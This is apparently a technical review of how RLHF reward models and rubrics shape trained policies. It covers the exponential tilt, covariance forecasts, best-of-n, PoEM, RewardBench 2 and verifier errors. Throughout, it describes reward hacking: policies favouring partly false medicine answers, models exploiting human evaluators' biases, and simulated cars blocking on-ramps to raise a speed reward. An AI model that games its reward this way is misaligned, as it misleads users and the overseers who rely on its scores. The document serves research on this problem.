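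To test whether iteration helps, Wolf and colleagues trained a policy with 410 million parameters against their small reward models. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model that stood in for human judges chose the better answer in each pair. They then trained a new reward model, followed by a new policy. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

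They compared three ways of using the preferences: keeping only the newest round, drawing a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and pooling everything. All three greatly improved on a single round and prevented the collapse in true quality that occurred when the first-round policy moved more than about 200 nats from the reference policy. Pooling worked best, though it makes training the reward model take longer each round. Sampling did only slightly better than using the newest round, which suggests that pooling helped mainly by supplying more data, and less by keeping older kinds of answers in the training data.

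The convergence theorem covers retraining on the newest data alone, which was not the most successful method. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the response depends only on the current model. In iterated RLHF, this holds if every round starts from the same reference policy, which was also the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized in the second round and did not recover, with its average true quality staying at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

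For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four in every setup the researchers tried. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the reward models were slowly approaching a stable one or were already close to a stable one that was still flawed. The simulated judge's standards also stayed fixed, so only the policy was adapting.

Wolf and colleagues argue that the theorem can't guarantee convergence here because the sensitivity condition generally fails. A small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy. In the medicine example, suppose a reward model scores answer B (the correct one with side effects) at 1.00 and answer C (the partly false list) at 0.99. Training hard enough would lead to a policy that almost always gives B. If the next reward model scored B at 0.98, the same training would lead to C, and true quality would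 fall from 0.9 to 0.2. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) similarly argues, in mathematical terms, that optimizing a misspecified reward may make the policy jump suddenly. It interprets an earlier finding, that RLHF taught models to exploit human evaluators' biases, as a real case of this.

Iterated RLHF won't necessarily diverge when the condition fails, and in these experiments the reward models did improve from round to round. But without the condition, a developer can't assume that a small change in the reward will produce only a small change in the policy. How abruptly the policy changes depends on beta. With Wolf and colleagues' beta of 0.0001, a policy that always gave C would lose only 0.0003 points to the KL penalty, far less than the 0.01-point difference between the scores of B and C.

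## Calculating the policy that training would produce

Economists have to infer what people want and what a change costs them. A developer who uses RLHF has written both into the training code. For each prompt, training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − beta × KL(π, π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and KL(π, π_ref) is the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference policy. In the terms of strategic classification, the reward is what the agent gains from an answer, the penalty is its cost of changing, and the policy that maximizes J is its best response.

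This problem has an exact solution, the exponential tilt:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/beta) / Z.

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/beta). Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Putting the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term turns the objective into

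J(π) = −beta × Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/beta)) ].

The denominator equals Z × π*(y), so

J(π) = beta × ln Z − beta × KL(π, π*).

The term with ln Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the only optimum. Any other policy has a lower objective value, by beta times its KL divergence from π*.

The formula is older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through statistical physics and control theory, where in 2007 Emanuel Todorov used KL divergence as the penalty for controlling a system. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief that the reward updates. The formula is also McFadden's formula for travel choices if the value of an answer is ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/beta,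 where the first term represents habit and the second represents incentive.

Adding a constant to every score still changes nothing, but multiplying every score by four has the same effect as dividing beta by four. A developer who moves a rubric from a 1-point to a 4-point scale without changing beta therefore makes the trained policy favor high-scoring behavior more strongly.

### The medicine rubric at three values of beta

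The medicine rubric gives A (no side effects named) 0 points, B (true side effects) 1 point and C (a long, partly false list) 1.5 points. With beta at 0.5, the products are 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 for A, 0.25 × e² = 1.85 for B and 0.05 × e³ = 1.00 for C. Dividing by their total, 3.55, gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.52 and 0.28. The table also shows results for a larger and a smaller beta. The last column shows the share of differing pairs on which the rubric and true quality agree.

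| | A | B | C | KL, in nats | Rubric score | True quality | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.655 | 79% |
| Beta 1 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.671 | 61% |
| Beta 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.643 | 34% |
| Beta 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.55 | 1.27 | 0.485 | 3% |

The probabilities 0.02, 0.40 and 0.58 in the earlier reweighting example come from the bottom row. True quality peaks when beta is close to 1 and falls back to the log's level when beta is about 0.57. The rubric is the same in every row, so whether it improves the model depends on beta. Agreement falls because pairs of A and B, the only pairs the rubric ranks correctly, become rare as A disappears.

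The penalty is also why the last policy doesn't give C every time. Always giving C would score 1.5 points, but that policy is 3.0 nats from the reference policy, so the penalty would be 0.75 and the net score 0.75. The tilted policy has a net score of 0.89.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four patterns that true quality can follow as optimization gets stronger: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or an immediate decline. The medicine rubric follows the second pattern. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real model that was steered by a reward during generation, without training. The model showed no reward hacking at a steering strength (1/beta) of 0.5. At higher values, the average reward kept rising, but the model's win-or-tie rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4 dropped below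 40%.

A developer can make the same calculation from real outputs. The importance weight of each sampled answer is proportional to e^(r/beta), so the self-normalized estimate of any trait f under the tilted policy is

Σ f(y_i) e^(r(y_i)/beta) / Σ e^(r(y_i)/beta),

with the sums taken over several answers to the same prompt. This needs only scores. It avoids the token probabilities that caused trouble in Landesberg and Narayan's tests, but the sample still has to grow exponentially with the KL divergence.

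*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) tested an equivalent formula on a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model and a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model. The estimated gain in reward usually stabilized with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though small values of beta needed more. The paper suggests using the formula to choose between reward models, by calculating how much each would raise the score from a more trusted judge. Its experiments measured only the reward being optimized, so they don't show how well the method predicts true quality.

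### A covariance rule for side effects

For small changes there is a simpler rule. Let t = 1/beta, so that t = 0 is the reference policy and a larger t means harder optimization. The average of a trait f under the tilted policy is

F(t) = Σ π_ref(y) f(y) e^(t r(y)) / Σ π_ref(y) e^(t r(y)).

Differentiating this gives

F′(t) = average of f × r − average of f × average of r,

which is the covariance of the trait with the reward under the policy at t. At t = 0 that policy is the one that produced the log, so for a large beta

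change in the trait ≈ covariance in the log / beta.

This resembles the best response in the Nairobi phone experiment, where people changed a behavior by the payment divided by the cost.

In the medicine log, the average of rubric score times true quality is 0.240, and the product of their averages is 0.213. The covariance is therefore +0.027, and the rule predicts that true quality will rise:

| | Predicted by the covariance rule | Exact |
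|---|---|---|
| Beta 1 | 0.682 | 0.671 |
| Beta 0.5 | 0.709 | 0.643 |
| Beta 0.25 | 0.764 | 0.485 |

The rule gets the direction right at first but is badly wrong later, because it uses the covariance from the log, where C is rare. The actual covariance turns negative once C becomes common.

The rule is more useful for finding side effects. A developer can measure any trait of the sampled answers, such as length, number of headings or refusals, and calculate its covariance with the new reward. Dividing by the trait's standard deviation makes traits comparable. Suppose answers A, B and C have 60, 100 and 200 words. The covariance of length with the rubric score is 15 words, or 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for true quality. The rule therefore predicts that training will increase length almost three times as much as quality, in standard deviations, even though length isn't in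 the rubric. At a beta of 1, it predicts about 15 extra words per answer, while the exact calculation gives about 20.

The developer has to calculate the covariance among answers to the same prompt, because training compares those answers with each other. Across prompts, long answers may score well only because some questions are easy and also call for detail. A log with one answer per prompt can't separate differences between answers from differences between prompts, so the developer would have to sample more answers from the reference policy.

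Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the rule with 54 training runs in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They started from six 1.7-billion-parameter policies that had already been through RLHF, so they used the covariance with the change in reward (the new score minus the old one). They made eight altered reward models that gave higher or lower scores for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, plus a placebo that kept the original's preferences. They sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and fixed their forecasts before the runs.

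Wang and colleagues excluded two of the altered reward models, under a rule set in advance, because they made many answers hit the length limit. The other six gave 24 forecasts for the four kinds of formatting. In 20 of these, the predicted direction was the same for all six starting policies, and all 20 were correct after 200 training steps. With one fitted multiplier per trait, the covariances explained 82% of the changes in headers, list markers and length.

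The covariance rule's main advantage over a simpler method was in predicting changes in length. The simpler method measured how much each reward model rewarded each kind of formatting and predicted the policy's response from that. It explained only 7% of the changes in length, compared with 84% for the covariance rule. No one had set out to reward length, but long answers with headers scored better under some of the altered reward models.

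The forecasts of quality were accurate only early in training. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the original reward model's score and the score from two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted ranking of the six altered rewards by their effect on this gap correlated at 0.94 with the actual ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The ranking did not reverse for three ordinary upgrades, in which a reward model trained on more data replaced the original, so the rule may stay accurate longer for some kinds of change than for others.

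### Best-of-n sampling as a preview

Developers can also use best-of-n sampling to see actual answers that a new reward favors. This method draws n answers to a prompt from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It requires no training, and a log with several answers per prompt may already contain the samples needed.

For the medicine prompt, best-of-n returns C if there is at least one C among the n answers, and returns A only if all of them are A:

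| n | A | B | C | Rubric score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.655 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.698 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.28 | 0.507 |

True quality again rises and then falls, so a developer who read the winners at n = 16 would notice the false lists. But the preview isn't exact. A tilted policy with a beta of 0.59 has almost the same rubric score as best-of-4 (0.86) and the same KL divergence (about 0.46 nats), but its true quality is only 0.657. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, while the tilted policy also depends on how far C outscores B.

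Researchers often calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n from the formula

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers had assumed it was exact. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in n attempts, which is usual for long text. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing as n increases. For best-of-4 in the medicine example, the formula gives 0.64 nats and the true figure is 0.46.

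Because the bound grows with the logarithm of n, 1,000 samples give at most 5.9 nats, and reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples. No feasible number of samples would be enough to reveal in advance the collapse that Wolf and colleagues saw beyond about 200 nats.

Within its range, best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues varied n from 1 to 10,000 and found that its reward was at or near the theoretical maximum for each KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also found that one formula for gains in true reward fitted both best-of-n and tilted policies.

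### Composing models trained on other rewards

A company that has trained models on several rewards has another source of information. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use such models to predict what training on a new reward would produce. Their method starts from the exponential tilt. If the new reward is a weighted sum of old rewards, with weight α_k on reward k, the optimal new policy is proportional to

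π_ref(y) × Π [ π_k(y) / π_ref(y) ]^α_k,

where π_k is the model trained on reward k and Π means that the terms are multiplied together.

Suppose a developer has trained one medicine model on the side-effect rubric and another on a check that gives A and B one point each and C none, both with a beta of 0.5. The new reward is the sum of the rubric score and the check score, so both weights are 1.

| | A | B | C |
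|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the side-effect rubric | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Trained on the accuracy check | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Composed policy | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Tilting by the combined reward gives exactly the composed policy. Its true quality is 0.786, far higher than tilting by the rubric alone gives at any beta.

For most new rewards, nobody knows the weights. PoEM estimates them as follows:

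1. Sample several answers to each of a few hundred prompts and score them with the new reward.
2. For each answer and each old model, calculate ln(π_k / π_ref), the log-ratio. Multiplied by beta, this is the reward for which that model would be optimal, apart from a constant for each prompt.
3. Subtract each prompt's average from the scores and log-ratios, then find the weights by regressing the scores on the log-ratios.
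4. Test the regression on prompts that it did not use. The share of the variation in the new reward that it explains is the coverage score.
5. If coverage is high enough, generate text by combining the models' probabilities one token at a time. If it is low, abstain or train a new model.

Combining probabilities token by token only approximates the formula for whole answers. In a check on three combined rewards, correcting for the approximation error barely changed the reward.

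Hamidieh and colleagues compared the composed policies with models they trained directly on each new reward. Most of the models had 0.6 billion parameters. For mathematics, they combined a model trained for correct answers with one trained for short answers. On three mixtures of the two rewards, PoEM's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's, and its average answer length was within 15 tokens. The better of the two single-reward models differed from the directly trained model by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

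They also trained models on 20 simple rewards computed from the text, such as readability and vocabulary diversity, and made 32 mixtures of these rewards. With weights from the regression, PoEM's median error was 28% of the reward gained by direct training. A second training run with a different random seed differed from the first by 12%. These results depend on adjusting how strongly PoEM applies the old models' changes, because the training algorithm ignored the scale of each reward. For eight mixtures of learned reward models, which needed no adjustment, the median error was 5%.

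A policy can match the reward of a trained model and still behave differently. When the old models came from DPO, a method that trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, PoEM recovered most of the reward on the 32 mixtures. But even with the true weights, it was closer to the directly trained model than the reference policy was on only 13 mixtures. When the old models were trained on their own fresh outputs, it was closer on all 32.

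Rewards that are not mixtures of old ones are harder. Hamidieh and colleagues left out each model in turn and predicted it from the others. This table shows the median share of the reward gain that PoEM recovered:

| Left-out models | Higher coverage | Lower coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 simple rewards, trained on fresh outputs | 55% | 22% |
| 20 simple rewards, trained with DPO | 69% | 29% |
| 10 varied reward models | 60% | 43% |

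Predictions with higher coverage were better in all three groups but still missed a large part of the gain. The cut-off for abstaining also varies: it was 0.3 for the simple rewards, but all ten varied reward models scored below that on the version of coverage used for them, so the table splits them at their median. In another group of four reward models, coverage was close to zero, but PoEM still recovered 56% to 83% of the gain because the reward models largely agreed with one another.

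PoEM did best on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It recovered the whole gain using models trained on five smaller reward models from the same family, and came closer to the directly trained policy than a second training run did. With nine models trained on reward models from other groups, it recovered 60% of the gain.

Coverage can also miss reward hacking. If a rare kind of answer exploits a flaw in the new reward, and the sample contains no such answers, coverage can be high while the prediction is badly wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test whether PoEM predicts rare failures.

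### Why real training departs from the formula

The tilt describes a policy that has finished optimizing and can give every answer any probability. Real training often falls well short of that optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the theoretical maximum with three widely used training methods: PPO and GRPO, which learn from a model's own scored answers, and DPO. At every KL divergence they tested, all three earned substantially less reward than the maximum, even after an extensive search for good settings. One possible reason they give is that these methods use fewer samples per prompt than best-of-n. A training algorithm can only reinforce answers it samples. Sixteen samples from the medicine policy include at least one C 56% of the time, but they would almost always miss an answer whose probability is one in 10,000.

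The algorithm can also change the objective. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of answers, so multiplying all the rewards by four would shift the tilt sharply but have no effect on GRPO. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the policy GRPO settles on combines the reward and the reference policy differently from the tilt.

Wang and colleagues measured how far training falls short of the formula. With beta at 0.005, the covariance rule implies a multiplier of 1/beta, or 200, but the multipliers that fitted their runs after 200 steps were between 41 and 49. In separate 400-step runs with three values of beta, they raised the reward for formatting. Beta had almost no effect on how fast formatting increased at first, when the learning rate and the number of steps matter more. The increase later leveled off at about half of what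 the formula implies. The results fitted an effective beta about 0.0065 higher than the one they set, as if the training process itself also held the model back. The same correction did not work when they lowered the reward for formatting.

Some developers set beta so low that the number of training steps, rather than the penalty, limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. With Wolf and colleagues' beta of 0.0001, a difference of 0.01 points between two answers multiplies their relative probability by e^100. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that as beta approaches zero, the optimal policy picks the highest-scoring answer that the reference policy could give. Ordinary training runs don't get that far. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. A developer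 can therefore calculate the tilt for a range of betas and use the one whose KL divergence matches what earlier runs reached. If those runs ended about 0.6 nats from the reference policy, the relevant row of the medicine table is the one for a beta of 0.5, even if the code sets a different beta.

Very rare answers are a harder problem. Suppose the medicine model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving answer E, a list of every side effect of every drug it knows, which earns 5 points on the rubric. The tilt gives E a probability of 0.6% at a beta of 0.5 and 93% at 0.25. Real training might never draw E and so never reinforce it. Or it might find E sooner than expected from a one-in-a-million chance, because each update that favors C can make other long lists more likely too. The formula misses this effect because it treats every answer separately. A log of 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of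 containing E, so a tilt calculated from the log would almost certainly leave it out.

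## Reward models: what offline accuracy says about training results

Few developers calculate a tilted policy before they choose a reward model. More often they check the model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly in a fixed set that people or stronger models have already judged. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) needed about 8 minutes to test a reward model with 8 billion parameters, but two days on 16 GPUs to train each policy. If accuracy predicted the trained policy's performance well, developers could skip most of those training runs.

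### How a small average error can ruin a policy

Suppose answer C, the long and partly false list, is much rarer than before. The log contains 74.9% A, 25% B and 0.1% C. A reward model scores A and B at their true quality, 0.6 and 0.9, but scores C at 1.0 instead of 0.2. Its average error on the log is only 0.0008, and it ranks 99.5% of differing pairs correctly. But C has the highest score, so a policy that maximizes the reward will always give C. The true quality of its answers will be 0.2, whereas always giving B would achieve 0.9. This shortfall of 0.7 is the policy's regret.

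In 2024 Fluri and co-authors proved that no fixed level of average error rules out high regret in every case. A low enough error rules it out in any given case, but the level required falls as the bad answers become rarer. In this example the level is 0.0007, and it would be 0.0000007 if C had a probability of one in a million. Fluri and co-authors also showed that penalties for leaving the reference policy don't remove the problem. Here, a beta of 0.05 keeps C below 3% of answers, but with a beta of 0.01 the trained policy gives C 99% of the time.

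By a standard inequality, the reward model's average error on the trained policy's answers is at most its root mean squared error on the log times the root mean square of the importance weights. For a policy that always gives C, this bound is 0.025 × 31.6, or about 0.8, which is the model's full error on C. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a similar bound, in which an "amplification factor" measures how far the policy is from the reward model's training data.

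These are worst cases, and a real training run may stop long before it reaches them. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that reward errors on sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect a policy in a training run of fixed length, even if the algorithm uses the exact gradient instead of estimating it from sampled answers. But the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, and the proof covers only a simplified policy with a single prompt.

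### A correlation that breaks under optimization

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking for rewards that have a positive correlation, r, with true quality on the reference policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a reward has lower true quality than the reference policy.

One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable reward there because faster traffic means shorter journeys when cars drive normally. After training, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to a highway, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

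Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the change in true quality:

ΔQ / σ_Q ≥ (1/r) × [ ΔR / σ_R − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ].

ΔQ and ΔR are the changes in average true quality and average reward from the reference policy to the new one, and σ_Q and σ_R are the standard deviations of true quality and reward under the reference policy. χ² is the chi-square divergence (the variance of the importance weights). The limit holds because the reward can be split into a part that follows true quality and a part uncorrelated with it. A given chi-square divergence limits how much a policy can raise the uncorrelated part, so any further gain in reward has to come from true quality.

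The original medicine log, with 5% C, gives r = 0.32 for the side-effect rubric. The formula then gives these limits for the three tilted policies:

| Beta | Chi-square divergence | Lowest possible change in true quality | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | +0.012 | +0.016 |
| 0.5 | 1.74 | −0.013 | −0.012 |
| 0.25 | 6.45 | −0.275 | −0.170 |

A developer could therefore have known from the log that a beta of 1 was safe, and that smaller values might not be. Estimating r requires trusted quality judgments for a sample of the log, and the sample has to include the answers that cause trouble. In a sample with only As and Bs, the rubric and true quality have a correlation of exactly 1, so the square root is zero and the formula wrongly implies that any increase in the rubric score will improve quality.

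The formula also suggests a different penalty for training. In place of beta times the KL divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract

λ × √χ², with λ = σ_R × √(1 − r²).

For the medicine rubric, λ is 0.48. The two penalties differ most for very rare answers. Answer E, the one-in-a-million list of every side effect of every drug, scores 5 points. With a beta of 0.25, the KL penalty for always giving E is 3.5 points, which leaves a net gain of 1.5. The chi-square penalty is about 480 points.

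RLHF penalizes a policy for differing from the reference policy in the probabilities of its actions, which for a chatbot are its answers. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize differences in how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, because small changes in action can add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a reward that emphasized the cost of insulin led to a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but over time the patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

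In that simulation, penalties on actions did not improve on the reference policy's true reward of −72,600, while the chi-square penalty on states and actions raised it to −47,600. Training directly on the true reward achieved −43,400. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing states and actions, so only the choice of divergence matters. In the RLHF experiment, true reward was 16.37 for the reference policy, 16.81 with the KL penalty, 16.94 with the chi-square penalty and 9.16 with no penalty. These figures are for the best strength of each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they could measure the true reward.

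### Why the spread of scores matters

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the distances between them matter too. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers that a policy is likely to write, training has little to work with. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

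(average variance of scores within a prompt)^(−1/3).

Suppose one reward model gives A, B and C their true qualities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2, while another gives them 0.60, 0.61 and 0.59. Both rank every pair correctly. But on the original medicine log, the second model's rewards have about a thousandth of the variance of the first's, so the minimum time to train an agent on it is about ten times as long.

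Multiplying the second model's scores by 33 would solve this problem, and researchers usually put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't help much if the scores vary mainly between prompts, for example because the reward model scores every answer to an easy question high and every answer to a hard question low.

For a simplified policy that can adjust each answer's probability separately, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to improve true quality than training with one that misranks almost every pair. The variance of the rewards depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates good answers from terrible ones may be useful for a weak policy that writes both, but nearly useless for a strong policy that writes only good ones. In their experiments, with models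 of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a reward model with higher variance sometimes produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

Shang and colleagues add that some ranking errors can help. Policy gradient methods, the usual family of training algorithms, reinforce common answers faster than rare ones. A common answer of middling quality can therefore crowd out a rare excellent one, and a reward model that underrates the middling answer can prevent this. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both could lead it to learn both. In other cases, half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

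### RewardBench 2 and model lineage

*RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

Malik and colleagues compared these scores with results from two uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from one policy on seven other benchmarks and used each of 113 reward models to pick the best one. The average score on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the average result on those benchmarks.

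They then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* score | Trained policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but low-scoring | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
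| Different lineage or different prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

In the top row, the benchmark scores span 19 points, but the trained policies differ by only 1.2. The reward models in the bottom row have some of the best benchmark scores but led to clearly worse policies. Without the three low-scoring reward models, the published figures for the other 14 give a correlation of −0.72 between the benchmark score and the trained result.

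A model's lineage is the sequence of models it descends from. The clearest evidence of its effect comes from two reward models trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes. One started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model the policy also started from. It scored 67.9 on the benchmark and raised the policy's average to 60.4. The other started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored 72.9, but raised the average only to 54.5. Both starting models were built from the same base model, so even a fairly small difference in lineage can matter.

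Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, though they did not show that this causes the difference in training. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the published reward model directly.

### Other tests of accuracy as a predictor

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a closer relationship between accuracy and RLHF results in an earlier study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They made 10 reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model by reversing different shares of the preference labels in the training data. They treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairs. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results. This setup favors accuracy,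 because random label errors make reward models differ mainly in how noisy they are. Real reward models may also differ in which flaws they have.

Wen and colleagues also looked for test sets that better predict how the policy will perform. Including more answers per prompt helped, even with the same annotation budget, but using answers from the policy to be trained did not consistently help. The most informative pairs for PPO contrasted a top answer with a middling one, while those for best-of-n contrasted a middling answer with a poor one. This is probably because PPO changes the policy more, so more of the answers that the reward model scores are very good.

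Also in 2024, Frick and co-authors compared reward-model benchmarks with the results of DPO training. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that DPO uses fixed data, so this test can't show what happens when a policy keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score.

Lai and colleagues tested that case with reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing the better answer. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When they used each model to train the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

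On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with written reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply but give its bullet points as the reason. Across about seven reward models, accuracy correlated with the trained policies' results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of cases with both the right choice and matching reasons correlated with those results at 0.92 to 0.96. Checking the reasons in the same stored answers can thus give more information about training results than accuracy alone, but with so few models, one collapsed policy can strongly affect a correlation.

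Shang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 13 reward models, four starting policies and three training runs for each combination. They also tried a modified accuracy that ignores a ranking error if the wrongly preferred answer still scores below the policy's average, since training won't reinforce that answer much. The modified measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

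| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation with offline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4 |

The figures are not fully comparable, partly because a correlation depends on how much the reward models differ. Malik and colleagues included very bad ones, while on one of the benchmarks that Lai and colleagues used, all the accuracies were between 73% and 76%. A low correlation within that narrow range doesn't mean that a reward model with 50% accuracy would do as well as those models.

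Experiments outside language models give similar results. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, trained a real robot arm with five versions of a reward model on three tasks. The correlation between how well a version ranked recorded attempts and the robot's success rate was 0.40, which was not statistically significant with only 15 combinations of version and task. The offline test did identify one broken reward. On the cup-stacking task, the original reward model gave about half credit before any cup had moved, and training with it cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

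*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five methods of learning a reward from just 60 comparisons, on 12 simulated control tasks. Some methods produced reward models that predicted held-out preferences clearly better than others. Zhou and Biyik then used the reward models for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded behavior without new attempts. The resulting policies performed similarly to one another, and about as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. This may be because offline methods keep a policy close to the recorded behavior, so it has little opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

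### Choosing and rejecting reward models

Offline scores could have helped in choosing among the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO. Rejecting every model that scored below 45 would have removed the three that scored low despite sharing the policy's lineage, including the two that produced the worst policies. For best-of-16, choosing the model with the highest benchmark score would also have given the best result of the 17.

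For PPO, the same choice would have produced a policy that averaged 54.5, barely above the 54.1 it started from. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that ranked thirteenth on the benchmark. A developer could have avoided most of this shortfall by considering only reward models with the same lineage and similar training prompts, but could not have used the benchmark to identify the best of the remaining nine.

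An average score can also hide a serious weakness in one area. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which focus on where a reward model does badly, predict training results better than average scores do. Even a pessimistic score doesn't show how low beta can safely be set, because that depends on the answers the policy will start to write.

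## Rubrics: how grading errors grow during training

Unlike a reward model's score, a rubric's score shows which parts of an answer contributed to it, so researchers can track a verifier's mistakes on each criterion as the policy changes. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured two verifiers' mistakes on an untrained model's outputs, then trained policies against each verifier and measured again as the outputs changed.

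They also separated verifier errors from omissions in the rubric. The medicine rubric omits the requirement that the side effects be true, so even a perfect verifier would credit answer C, the partly false list. If the rubric did require true side effects and the verifier still credited C, that would be a verifier error.

### The verifiers and the panel

The reward in these experiments was

R = [ Σ w_k g_k over desirable features + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) over faults ] / Σ |w_k|,

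where w_k is the weight of criterion k, negative for faults, and g_k is 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion describes the answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for naming the main side effect, 1 for saying when to see a doctor and −2 for a false claim. An answer that names the side effect, omits the advice and makes no false claim scores (3 + 2) / 6, or 0.83. The rubrics in the study had only positive weights, so any criterion about errors had to ask for their absence.

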